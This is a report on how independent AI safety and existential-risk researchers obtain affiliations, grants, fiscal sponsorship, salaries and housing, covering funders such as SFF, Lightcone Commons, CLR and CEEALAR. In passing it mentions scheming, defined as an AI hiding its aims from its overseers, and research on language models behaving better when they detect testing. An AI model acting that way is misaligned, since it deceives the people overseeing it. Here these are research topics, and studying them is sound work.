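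An IGDORE affiliation might therefore suggest a little more about how someone works. Outsiders can check whether Hanna has published her transcripts, for example, more easily than they can judge whether she is a serious scholar. But having a code of conduct doesn't mean that each paper is reviewed. Openness may also be unwise for some research on existential risk, such as work on how pathogens spread, though IGDORE's qualification that work be shared "when possible" seems to allow exceptions.

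IGDORE's known links with effective altruism are mostly personal. One is Taylor's place on the board. Another is a new affiliate who, when IGDORE invited groups interested in open and replicable science to set up spaces on its online forum, asked whether effective altruists would like one. The affiliate thought effective altruists could use it to meet people outside the movement who also wanted to improve how science works. IGDORE's stated mission doesn't mention existential risk.

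IGDORE's leadership appears to have changed in 2025. Di Maio (2025), in *And what is happening at IGDORE?*, reported that the founder had stepped down from the board earlier in the year and that Taylor, who had wanted a virtual institute for existential risk, was no longer a director or an IGDORE researcher. Di Maio, an affiliate, mentioned "pressures" on the founder and suspected a wider effort to undermine independent scholarship, but offered no evidence for either. This is one person's account, and neither the founder nor Taylor replied in the thread. The only person who replied asked whether other scholars were happy "with the transition", which suggests that IGDORE was carrying on. RIIS 2.0 still names IGDORE as an example of a second affiliation that its Fellows might hold, but that is weak evidence of how active it is now.

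At least one more organisation, the Seeds of Science Research Collective, existed by the end of 2024. Its announcement, listed on the EA Forum, is addressed to independent researchers. Anyone considering joining should ask what the collective's name on a paper would mean, whether it is a legal entity that can hold money, and who would keep its records if it closed.

### What members lose when an institute closes

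Members' published papers keep the old institute's name, but a reader who writes to an author's address there may get no reply. New papers are a more immediate problem. Anyone who submitted one from September 2024 to April 2025 had no current Ronin affiliation to list, because the old Ronin Institute had dissolved and the new one didn't exist yet. In May 2025, when the interim Council were still RIIS 2.0's only members, one scholar put the institute's name and new address on a manuscript because he expected to join soon. RIIS 2.0 now tells people not to list it until it has accepted them and they have paid, and to give their old affiliation an end date of 2024.

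The similar names cause further confusion. In November 2025, a chemist who had been writing "Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship" on his papers asked the separate group how to refer to the institute correctly. That group's website address differs from RIIS 2.0's by a hyphen. RIIS 2.0 strongly advises members not to write "Ronin Institute" on its own, because readers may think of the body that closed.

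Losing access to a grant can be much more serious. When an institute holds a grant for a researcher, the money is in the institute's account, and whether the researcher can move it elsewhere depends on the funder and the contract. In the mailing-list thread on grant funding, a former member said that at least two grantees had asked for help because they couldn't get at their money. Another said that donors had given just over $1,000 for her project and the institute had never paid it out, although she had already spent her own money on the project. Nobody has independently confirmed either account. If both are accurate, the unpaid donations were a nuisance, but being unable to get at a grant could have stopped someone's research.

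Records disappeared as well. The old website had listed the institute's grants, and once it was gone members found it harder to work out how much money there had been. The old board controlled the site and the email server, so RIIS 2.0 didn't get them. It did get the domain name, but only because a former president had owned it personally and chose to give it up. One member believed that a volunteer still had backups of the site. To avoid depending on this kind of luck, an institute could own its domain, deposit copies of its public records with another organisation, and agree in advance which charity would take over its grants.

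Hanna can protect herself more easily. She can give journals an email address she controls, put her papers in a public archive, and keep her own copies of agreements and receipts. She would also have less at stake in RIIS 2.0 than the grantees had in its predecessor. If RIIS 2.0 closed, she would lose an address and some contact with colleagues, but no research money, because it doesn't hold any for her.

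## How grants reach independent researchers

RIIS 2.0 can give Hanna an institutional affiliation, but it can't receive a grant for her. A small fund paid her first $60,000 directly to her, but some funders will pay only an organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave grants to Taylor, Wentworth and Shimi, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. If Hanna wants a second year of independent work, she has to find a funder that likes her research and perhaps also a charity willing to receive the money.

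### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, the group of funds it belonged to. The average grant was about $43,000, which would pay for roughly nine months of Hanna's time.

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, explained the decision to close it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He and the other managers had other work that felt more valuable to them, and many more grantmakers had entered AI safety since 2017. The fund also operated within a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants Parikh was most excited about created the most legal risk for the charity. He gave grants to individuals as one example. Such grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he gradually let the charity's constraints shape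 which grants he considered. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable, and most of the fund's grants caused no such trouble. This is one departing manager's account, but he wanted to make these grants, so his complaint is decent evidence that paying individuals is hard even for a willing funder.

EA Funds has replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team and about $1 million to start with. Individuals can apply at any time. Most grants will be below $150,000, and the team expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. The fund doesn't specify a standard grant length. Its whole starting sum could support 16 people like Hanna for a year, so how many researchers it can support depends heavily on whether it raises more.

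The new fund is also narrower. For now it will support work on pandemics or nuclear war only if it also involves AI, so Taylor's research on pandemic countermeasures would probably not qualify. Its managers think the field mainly lacks organisations, so they want to make founding one less risky. They note that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. Hanna may apply, but an applicant who plans to hire people fits the managers' aim better.

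The managers promise quick and reliable answers but have not yet committed to a number of weeks. They expect to be slower in the first few months and plan to publish figures before the end of 2026. Speed matters to researchers without a salary, and EA Funds points out that people who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a safer job instead.

About a quarter of the old fund's remaining money, roughly $0.9 million, goes to the new fund. The old managers will distribute the other $2.8 million, partly to people who had already applied and partly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, has just started.

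### Lightcone Commons and Manifund

Lightcone Commons lets several donors share the work of choosing grants. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and each donor decides which evaluators to trust and how much. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one donor is giving $10 million, another is giving $5 million, and both want to fund a $60,000 project, the first pays $40,000 and the second pays $20,000.

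The first round should distribute between $15 million and $25 million, and the organisers hope to run another about every three months. Individuals can apply without a charity behind them. The platform handles the checks and payments for a 3% fee, and evaluators receive another 2% of what they recommend, according to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*. This may be the most useful of the new arrangements for Hanna, because someone else deals with the legal difficulty Parikh described. The platform has no record yet of how quickly it pays.

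Manifund uses regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totalling $5.1 million. In the cycle from spring 2025 to June 2026, regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants.

More than half of those 146 grants were for less than $10,000. Several regrantors can fund the same project, so a recipient's total may be larger than any single grant, but most of the large totals went to organisations. Forethought, a research group, received $365,000 from five regrantors. The grants that look like support for one person include $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, $38,000 for "general career support", and $500 for emergency travel to a conference. It would be unusual for an individual to receive a full year's salary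 this way.

Regrantors don't always find the individuals they hope to fund. One regrantor, Hobbhahn, had wanted to support individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. But in December 2025 he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He said this was outside the category he had meant to fund.

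### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes far more, but Hanna can't apply to it on her own. Its general rules exclude individuals without a fiscal sponsor, and a researcher must have an agreement with one before applying (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). She would have to persuade a charity to sponsor her before either of them knew whether SFF would fund her.

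The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes grant recommendations, and other bodies pay the grants, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF's 2025 round was expected to lead to $34.92 million in grants, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). For 2026, SFF plans $20 million to $40 million in grants. Up to half of that is for the main track, and the rest is for two tracks on AI, freedom and fairness and for three themed rounds, including one on animal welfare and one on climate change. SFF sets no standard grant length.

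Applicants to SFF's main round might wait six to nine months for payment. Applications closed on 22 April 2026, and SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September. Payment then typically takes about 20 working days, but further checks can add one to three months. SFF also makes faster Speculation Grants, which it usually decides within a month and mostly pays within another. More than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, but this isn't the success rate for all applicants, because an application normally needs a Speculation Grant to enter a round.

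Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. As Open Philanthropy, it paid individuals to study or change careers as well as funding organisations, so people without an institution may be eligible for its grants. Its programmes and calls for proposals each set their own amounts, grant lengths and eligibility rules, and an independent researcher has to check the terms of whichever call is open.

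### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project made some of the largest grants that an independent researcher could in principle have won. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs it with other governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, and 60 received grants averaging around £450,000, from a total of about £27 million.

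The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) normally gave Alignment Project grants of £50,000 to £1 million and recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months. According to its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a lead applicant had to have an employment contract with an eligible organisation for the whole of the grant. But AISI also welcomed independent researchers and said it would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive and manage the money, though another answer says it would decide this case by case. Applicants who couldn't show previous work in the field were unlikely to succeed. The three projects that AISI chose to describe came from a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and from teams led by professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford.

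AISI also pays monthly in arrears, after the researcher has reported on milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. If Hanna's project cost £8,000 a month, somebody would have to lend her at least the first £8,000. A university can do this easily, but a small sponsor with many projects may not be able to.

The question is moot for now because applications are closed and a similar programme this year is unlikely, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute (AISI) had earlier said a second round would open in summer 2026. It expects to run more academic grant programmes, but Hanna may find those grants harder to get if they follow its earlier Challenge Fund. That fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at academic institutions and nonprofits, according to AISI's *Grants*.

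| Funder | Amount | Length | Can an individual without an institution apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually below $150,000 per grant | None stated | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million expected in the first round | None stated | Yes |
| Manifund regranting | $2.0 million in 146 grants in the latest cycle | Varies; some cover three months | In practice, yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned for 2026 | None stated | Only with a fiscal sponsor already in place |
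| Coefficient Giving | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million per project | 6–24 months | Through a host organisation; now closed |

### A few donors behind several funds

These funders are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Tallinn finances SFF's round and has joined the first Lightcone Commons round, as has Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has long paid for most of Coefficient Giving's work. Habryka managed the Long-Term Future Fund and runs Lightcone Commons, and Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund. Hanna would therefore learn less from being rejected by all of these funders than from several independent rejections.

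These connections can also help applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended a $50,000 grant for Wentworth to a private funder instead of paying it from the fund's donations, according to EA Funds' *December 2021* grant report. The fund has also passed almost all its open applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission. But newcomers have fewer connections, and a commenter on the closure post warned that bias was likely in so small a field because many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people who choose them.

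Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. However, Parikh reports that other funders are working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. In an appeal for donations, EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give to all causes. Even if the money arrives, large donors may find it easier to make a few large grants to organisations than to consider hundreds of people like Hanna.

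### The collapse of the Future Fund

Researchers had expected much more funding before. The Future Fund, whose competition Taylor entered, was making grants on a large scale in 2022, and people planned their careers around them. In November FTX went bankrupt. Decrypt's *FTX Foundation Shutters Effective Altruism Fund as Key Execs Resign* reports that the fund shut down and its senior staff resigned. The staff warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

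The effect on grantees depended on whether they had already been paid. Those still waiting for promised money lost an income, perhaps after leaving a job for it. Grantees who had been paid might have to return the money, because a US bankruptcy court can sometimes order people to return payments that a company made before it failed. Cautious grantees therefore had a reason not to spend their grants until they had legal advice. Independent researchers were badly placed in both cases, since they had no employer to cover a missing month's salary and no legal department. There is no known count of how many of them lost funding.

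People who had never applied to the Future Fund also faced more competition for the remaining money. In a later appeal for donations, Asya Bergal, then chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that the fund had put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants that met its standard for funding. She attributed this to uncertainty about future funding, so the collapse of FTX may be only part of the explanation.

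### From the agreement to the exit

Suppose a foundation now offers Hanna $100,000 for a second year but will pay only a US charity, so she needs a fiscal sponsor.

Hanna and the sponsor start with an agreement. The sponsor checks that her research fits its own charitable purpose, because it will be legally responsible for how the money is spent. The agreement should set the fee, state who approves spending and who will own the results and equipment, and explain how either side can end the arrangement. The terms for ending it are the part of the agreement Hanna will need most if the sponsor gets into trouble.

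The foundation then pays the sponsor and names Hanna's project as the purpose of the gift. The sponsor deducts its fee and records the rest as restricted funds, which a charity may spend only on the purpose the donor named. Hanna has a budget, but she never owns the money, which stays in the sponsor's bank account.

Next Hanna needs a contract. Ashgro, a US charity that sponsors AI safety projects, hires the project's leader as an employee, according to its *FAQs*. This could give Hanna a payslip, which landlords and banks like to see. Ashgro works with projects in most countries, but Hanna would need to ask how it would employ someone in Poland. A sponsor without a Polish payroll might employ her through a local company, or treat her as a contractor, which would leave her to arrange her own pension and insurance.

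Employment may also change a researcher's tax bill. Ashgro warns that its employees pay normal income tax on their salaries, even though Ashgro itself is tax-exempt. If a sponsor had paid Taylor his tax-free Brazilian grant as a salary, he might have owed tax, which could easily have exceeded the sponsor's fee.

During the year, Hanna sends her computing bills to the sponsor or pays them with a card it issued. The sponsor may require receipts in a particular format, or approval before she travels, which she may find slow after a year of spending her grant as she liked. US charities can't support candidates for office and may do only limited lobbying. These political limits hardly affect an experiment on language models, but they would matter if she wanted to campaign for a new law.

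Reporting requirements depend mainly on the funder. SFF doesn't ask for reports, though whoever pays out the grant may. AISI's researchers can expect monthly calls and financial reports. The sponsor files the annual tax return and keeps the accounts, but Hanna has to explain her findings herself.

The arrangement ends when the money runs out, or earlier if she takes a job or moves to another sponsor. She can't withdraw the balance. Depending on the agreement and the donor's conditions, the sponsor may transfer the money to another charity that will continue the project, or return it to the foundation.

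### Joining a charity or receiving a grant from one

Ashgro provides what lawyers call Model A, or comprehensive, sponsorship. Hanna's project becomes part of the charity, which employs her, has the final say over the project and owns what she buys for it. Anyone who sues over the research will normally sue the charity.

Other sponsors regrant the money to a separate organization. If Hanna already ran a small research association in Kraków, the US charity could accept the foundation's $100,000 and make its own grant to her association. The association would employ her, keep its own accounts and own its equipment, so Hanna would do more of the daily work and the sponsor much less. The sponsor would still have to make sure the money served a charitable purpose, so it couldn't promise to pass on whatever arrived without keeping some control over its use.

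Joining the charity usually solves more problems for someone with no organisation, because it provides a salary and an employer as well as a bank account. A regrant suits a group that already has staff and only needs access to American charitable money. Funders' rules can also determine which arrangement is possible. The Alignment Project required an employment contract with the host, which a sponsor that only regrants would not provide.

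A few funders have arranged sponsors themselves. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightspeed Grants accepted applications from individuals and used a service called Hack Club Bank to sponsor successful applicants where necessary. This is much easier for applicants than SFF's rule, because they don't have to find a sponsor before they know whether they will get a grant.

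### Six sponsors for work on existential risk

Ashgro is the closest match for Hanna among the known sponsors. As an example of a strong candidate, it describes an independent technical AI safety researcher who has a grant. It typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's income, depending on the project's size, staff and complexity. It handles accounting, legal work and tax compliance, and project leaders can check their remaining budget online.

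SparkWell, a programme of the charity Anti Entropy, launched with a fee of 7%. It offers tracks of 6, 12 or 24 months, after which a project is supposed to become an independent organisation. Its early projects included AI Safety Brazil and a shared office in New York. It also provides a mentor and help with setting up a legal entity, which Hanna doesn't want. She could end up with a charity to run and less time for research.

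Convergence Analysis does its own research on AI and also hosts a handful of outside teams. It receives their money, provides contracts, files returns and checks that spending is charitable. Its stated scope is AI safety, AI governance and the reduction of existential risk. Past and present clients include Modeling Cooperation and Technologies for Pandemic Defense, so unlike Ashgro, it has taken on at least one project outside AI.

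The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mainly serves research groups, especially those at universities, so it is a better match for a professor frustrated by slow university purchasing than for a researcher with no university. Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team combines sponsorship with help in areas such as recruitment and finance, which is most useful to new organisations with several staff. Beacon describes its clients as researchers who protect humanity from catastrophic risk, and offers them sponsorship, administrative support and protection from bureaucracy.

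| Sponsor | Fee | Main services | Typical clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of income | Employment, accounts, legal and tax compliance | AI safety projects, including individuals |
| BERI | Ask for the current rate | Sponsorship, research expenses | Existential risk groups, especially at universities |
| Rethink Priorities' Special Projects | Ask for the current rate | Sponsorship and wider operations support | New organisations |
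| Convergence Analysis | Ask for the current rate | Contracts, payments, tax returns, oversight | A handful of teams in AI and existential risk |
| SparkWell | 7% at launch | Sponsorship, mentoring, help in founding an organisation | Early projects that plan to become independent |
| Beacon | Ask for the current rate | Sponsorship and administrative support | Researchers on catastrophic risk |

All of these except Convergence Analysis appeared in May 2026 in the *Founder Toolkit*, a directory on the website AISafety.com. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues announced the directory that April in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (2026) and said they put substantial effort into keeping it accurate. So five of the six were probably operating in the spring. Convergence Analysis advertises its service separately in an undated offer. This doesn't prove that any of them is accepting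 new projects in October, since a small sponsor can be operating but full. The directory also lists Players Philanthropy Fund, a general sponsor with over 600 projects, which Hanna could try if the specialists turned her down.

### What sponsorship costs on $100,000

On a $100,000 grant, Ashgro would charge between $5,000 and $10,000 under its stated range, and SparkWell would charge $7,000 at its launch rate. If Hanna needs a full $100,000 after a 10% fee, she has to ask the foundation for about $111,000, so it helps to get a quote before writing the budget.

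The fee doesn't cover the ordinary costs of employing her. Suppose she needs $20,000 for computing, and payroll taxes and insurance add 20% to her salary. The grant would then leave her a salary of $62,500 before income tax with a 5% fee, or about $58,300 with a 10% fee. The difference is noticeable, but many other choices, such as how much computing to buy, would affect her salary more.

Founding a US charity would avoid the fee. The government charges only a few hundred dollars to apply, and organizations that expect at most $50,000 a year can often use a short form. Recognition then takes perhaps a few months, and can be backdated to the charity's founding if it applies within 27 months. Hanna's $100,000 in one year is too much for the short form, so she would have to complete the long one. She would also have to recruit a board, open a bank account, and set up payroll and bookkeeping.

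As a made-up example, suppose legal help, insurance, bookkeeping and filings cost Hanna $4,000 in the first year, and the paperwork takes her four weeks. At her current $60,000 a year, those weeks are worth about $4,600, which brings the total to $8,600. That's within the range of Ashgro's fee, and she would also be responsible for the tax returns.

The delay could cost her much more. If the foundation won't pay until the charity is officially recognized, and that takes six months, she needs $30,000 to live on in the meantime. A sponsor that already has charitable status can accept the grant as soon as it signs an agreement with her. Hanna could found a Polish charity instead, but an American foundation that pays only US charities would still not fund it, and a more flexible one might need to check that it is equivalent to a US charity.

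Sponsorship becomes less attractive as a project grows, because the fee rises in proportion to the budget while the cost of preparing a charity's accounts usually rises more slowly. On $1 million a year, even a 5% fee is $50,000, enough to pay for a part-time administrator. Ashgro describes sponsorship as suitable for projects that are temporary or too small to manage a charity of their own, and Hanna's project is both. Sponsorship would have been even more clearly worthwhile for the $20,000 for computing that she lost in her first year, since she would have received $18,000 after a 10% fee.

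### If a sponsor fails

A sponsor may hold most of Hanna's grant for months, so she depends on its finances as well as her own. The restriction on the grant gives her some protection, because the sponsor's directors aren't allowed to spend it on the sponsor's rent or on rescuing another project. In the United States, state officials who supervise charities can take action if the directors do. When a charity dissolves, its remaining assets must go to charitable purposes, normally through another charity, and can't go to its founders.

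These rules govern how the money may be used, but they don't guarantee that it will still be there if the sponsor fails. Sponsors often keep many projects' money in one bank account and track each share in their books. If a failing sponsor has already spent Hanna's $90,000 on its debts, the restriction may give officials grounds to sue, but there may be nothing left to recover. If the money is still there, creditors may try to claim it. Hanna's project has a stronger claim if the agreement says that the sponsor holds the funds only for the project, and if the sponsor's records show exactly how much is left. The old Ronin Institute's public accounts leave part of its restricted money unexplained.

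Hanna might also be unable to enforce the restriction herself. In comprehensive sponsorship her project is part of the failing charity, so she can't easily sue on the project's behalf. She could claim unpaid wages as an employee, but that claim wouldn't cover the research budget. The foundation may be better able to demand the money back, which is a good reason to tell it early if payments stop.

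Moving to a new sponsor may also require the funder's consent. Under AISI's rules, for example, the funding agreement is with the university and ends if the researcher moves to another one. A grantee whose sponsor closed halfway through a project might need a new agreement, even if none of the grant money was lost.

Hanna can reduce the risk before she signs. She can ask for the sponsor's latest accounts, find out how long it could run without new income, and have the agreement name another charity that would take over her project. She can also ask the foundation to pay in instalments. If it sends $25,000 a quarter and she spends each payment before the next arrives, she can lose at most one quarter's money if the sponsor suddenly fails. If the foundation went bankrupt, as FTX did, after the first instalment, she would still not get the other $75,000, because restrictions protect only money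 the sponsor has received.

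## Salaries, workplaces and computing

A fiscal sponsor can pay Hanna only while her grant lasts, and she still works alone in Kraków with whatever computing she can afford. A few organisations offer more. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research institute in London, employs people to pursue their own questions. CEEALAR, a charity in a former hotel in Blackpool, gives researchers a room, meals and company. Other schemes offer a desk or money for computing. No known scheme offers all of this for Hanna's subject in Kraków, so she has to decide which of these benefits she would move house or change her topic to get.

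### A salary for research on s-risks

CLR launched its affiliate scheme in June 2026, and four people had joined by November, according to CLR's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026). CLR employs them on one-year contracts, which both sides can agree to renew. Affiliates choose their own research focus, working hours and collaborators. As employees they are not strictly independent researchers, but they keep much of the freedom that makes independence attractive.

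The main restriction is that affiliates must work on reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An s-risk need not involve extinction, since in the worst cases enormous numbers of beings exist and suffer. CLR is most interested in s-risks that advanced AI could create, especially deliberate harm, for example when AI systems come into conflict or a malevolent person controls them.

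Within that subject, CLR wants people who differ from its staff. It asks for research agendas outside its current focus, ways to automate or speed up conceptual research, and neighbouring topics on which the applicant has strong views. One affiliate, James Faville, works on AI conflict and on acausal interactions, in which agents respond to each other's likely choices without any contact. John Massey questions existing strategies for reducing risk. Niki Dupuis connects CLR's theories to concrete stories of how AI might become far more powerful. Matthew Hampton is a master's student in Chicago, so CLR is evidently willing to take someone with other commitments. At least one of the four, Faville, had worked for CLR before.

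CLR doesn't publish its salaries, which it adjusts for location and personal circumstances and prorates for part-time work, so Hanna can't tell whether she would earn more than her $60,000. CLR would also cover her research expenses and trips to conferences and retreats, and give her budgets for training and wellbeing. By default, an affiliate meets a research manager once a week for coaching and feedback. This is close to what Taylor lacked when he had nobody detached to help him decide when to change direction, and it is about as much contact as Shimi had with Hubinger when Gleave approved his grant. The meetings can be held by video call, so Hanna wouldn't have to live near the office to benefit from them.

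Every quarter, affiliates report on their progress and plans, discuss the report with CLR and receive written feedback. CLR calls these reviews "light-touch", but renewal depends on the quality and contribution of the research. This may conflict with CLR's wish to back ambitious projects that need time to develop. An affiliate who starts in June will have written perhaps three reports when CLR decides on a second year. Someone building a new framework, of the kind Wentworth thinks alignment needs, might have little finished by then. Longer contracts would help, though they would cost CLR more whenever it chose the wrong person. No affiliate has reached the end of a contract yet, so it is not yet clear how CLR will judge unfinished work.

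The programme also doesn't help with the harder part of Hobbhahn's paradox. CLR wants researchers who can make substantive progress without close supervision and can show relevant earlier work. These are largely the skills that Hobbhahn says people learn from mentors. CLR sends newcomers to an introductory programme first. Weekly meetings with a manager will probably help good independent researchers improve, but people who need a manager to reach that level have to look elsewhere.

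Hanna would probably not get in either. Her experiment on whether language models behave better when they detect that they are being tested concerns AI safety in general. She could argue, perhaps correctly, that hidden misbehaviour makes deliberate harm by AI systems more likely, but she would be inventing that justification after the fact, as Wentworth saw academics do.

CLR prefers affiliates to live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. It can sponsor UK visas in most cases, and affiliates in London get a desk. It considers remote affiliates if it can employ them in the country where they live, and may pay for a co-working space there. They don't have to keep British hours but should be available for occasional calls. CLR also welcomes part-time affiliates, preferably for at least a quarter of full-time hours, and they may keep a post at another institution. CLR clearly believes that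 people can do this research remotely, but its preference for two cities suggests it thinks remote researchers miss out on something. Paying for retreats is a fairly cheap way to make up for part of that.

### Fellowships and looser ties

Close equivalents of CLR's scheme are hard to find. At many research centres, an "affiliate" has a job elsewhere and gets a page on the website and invitations to seminars, but no salary. Hanna can therefore infer very little from the word alone about what she would receive.

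Some fellowships offer a similar choice of subject for a shorter time. GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, runs a seasonal fellowship with a research track that lets each participant spend three months on a project of their choice, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Fellows also attend seminars and meet other researchers and practitioners. A fellowship like this can start a project or a career, but Hanna would need four in a row to fill a year, with four applications and possibly four moves.

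Pivotal, another fellowship, ran for nine weeks in London in early 2026. According to an advertisement for it, Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, 70% of the previous cohort's fellows who applied for an extension received funding to continue for up to six months. A full extension would bring the total to about eight months, much closer to CLR's year. The 70% figure comes from the programme itself and excludes fellows who didn't apply, so it doesn't measure the share of the whole cohort that continued.

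The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, offers little but can still be of some use. It has never had a central office. In past years it invited people anywhere in the world to ask for advice or suggest a joint project, though most of those who responded could expect a conversation rather than a post. An hour with a specialist might have saved Hanna two months on a bad design, but it would not have given her an income. It is unclear whether the institute is taking on new collaborators in 2026.

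### A room in Blackpool

CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, opened in 2018 as the EA Hotel. Greg Colbourn founded it in Blackpool, a seaside town in north-west England where property is cheap, to house people working on problems that effective altruists consider important. It later expanded into the building next door and increased its capacity by 70%, according to CEEALAR. Residents receive what the trustees describe as a grant, most of which is accommodation and food.

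As of April 2026, CEEALAR offered a first stay of up to six weeks to people working on reducing existential risk. Residents can then apply for extensions of up to three months at a time, up to twelve months in total. They pay between nothing and £900 a month, depending on their circumstances, for a private or shared bedroom, workspace and vegan food. Some also get a stipend if they need one. CEEALAR usually decides within two weeks, but may wait until eight weeks before arrival so that it can match people who will be there together.

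CEEALAR is nearly the opposite of CLR in that it asks for no qualifications. It accepts people early in their careers and decides on extensions based on their progress, their contribution to the community and how well the project still fits its mission. In its November 2025 appeal for donations, *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, it argued that many capable people fail to get grants because they have no track record that a funder can assess. Staff who live and work alongside someone can see how they think and react to setbacks, then decide whether to support them for longer.

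This is a sensible way to test people cheaply. CEEALAR's 2026 budget implies a cost of £13,500 per place a year, so a six-week stay costs about £1,560. For the price of Hanna's $60,000 grant, CEEALAR could try out about 29 people. However, in six weeks staff can judge whether someone works hard and takes criticism better than they can judge whether the research is good. The projects Hobbhahn described went wrong only later, and staff without training in a resident's subject might not notice even then.

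CEEALAR hosted 66 grantees in 2025 up to the November appeal. If it had about 20 at any one time, the average stay was a little over three months. That is long enough to finish a small project or prepare for a job, but most residents evidently don't stay for years to do independent research.

Hanna could apply as she is, since CEEALAR covers AI safety as a whole. As a Polish citizen, she can visit the United Kingdom without a visa. Most grantees arrive this way or on an ordinary visitor visa, but these visits are normally limited to six months, so she would need another right to stay for the full twelve. She would also need to check what work a visitor may do. If she has a partner working or a child at school in Kraków, the offer is much less attractive, however cheap it is.

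### What a place costs

CEEALAR's full budget for 2026 was £270,000 (about $355,000) for around 20 people at a time, or about £13,500 per person a year and £1,125 a month. In late 2023 it put its running costs at £12,500 a month for an average of 20 grantees, or £625 each, so the 2026 figure is 80% higher.

Part of the increase probably comes from paying for management. Colbourn ran the charity part-time and without pay until the summer of 2025, when Attila Ujvari became its first paid, full-time director. The 2026 budget also included new programmes and more capacity, so it is higher than the cost of just keeping the house open for 20 people.

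However, the calculation assumes that the rooms are full. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* states that grantees occupied only 56% of capacity in the year to October 2024, against a target of 80%. If 20 residents correspond to the target, 56% would mean 14 residents, and the same budget would come to about £19,300 each. The true increase per resident would be smaller because food for 14 people costs less than food for 20, but the building and most of the staff would cost the same.

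Residents' payments also reduce the cost to donors. A grantee who pays the full £900 a month covers 80% of the £1,125. CEEALAR also takes paying guests, whom it calls patrons, from £30 a night, and says that their payments subsidise the grantees. A patron paying the minimum rate also pays about £900 a month, which is less than an equal share of the budget but still helps if the room would otherwise be empty.

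CEEALAR is cheaper for donors partly because its residents bear more of the cost. A year of Hanna's work costs $60,000, which is 3.4 times the £13,500 (about $17,750) for a resident. CEEALAR's operations manager made a similar comparison some years ago in the comments on Colbourn's Manifund page for the project, putting the cost of funding independent researchers elsewhere at about three times CEEALAR's. But a grant has to cover not only a room and meals but also tax, pension, insurance and equipment, which a resident without a stipend has to pay for some other way, often from savings.

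Some of the saving also comes from the location. One commenter on the same page wrote that he would broadly prefer CEEALAR to funding independent researchers, and called the price very good for London. Another pointed out that the building is in Blackpool, several hours north and in his view a much less desirable place to live. David Moss, who lived in Blackpool for just over a year, largely because of the hotel, would choose the town over London even if prices were the same. For someone who wants to meet funders and employers regularly, a cheap room may not make up for being four hours from London.

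### Repeated shortages of money

CEEALAR has come close to running out of money several times. In 2019, when it was called the EA Hotel, it appealed for help with costs of about £5,700 a month. In late 2023 its largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, turned it down, and CEEALAR had enough money for less than four months. An emergency grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund arrived in 2024, when CEEALAR had just over a month of money left. It then received another year of funding from the EA Infrastructure Fund.

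The official accounts show why the average year looks healthier than the actual months. These are the figures in the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the charity:

| Year to 31 October | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £214,220 | £211,630 |
| 2022 | £154,650 | £132,760 |
| 2023 | £184,510 | £196,160 |
| 2024 | £284,500 | £165,580 |

Over the four years CEEALAR received about £132,000 more than it spent. Nearly all of that surplus came in the last year, when it also almost closed. Both could happen in one year because its income arrives in a few large grants, which the trustees say makes it difficult to keep reserves steady. They also blame the low occupancy partly on the shortage of funds. Empty rooms raise the cost per resident, which makes the next grant application less persuasive.

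By November 2025 CEEALAR again had about four months of funding left, enough to last only until March. Three months earlier, the trustees had written that a large grant covered operating costs until the middle of 2026. Neither that statement nor the November appeal explains the difference. Faster spending under the new director may be one reason, since the planned budget for 2026 was 63% higher than actual spending in the year to October 2024.

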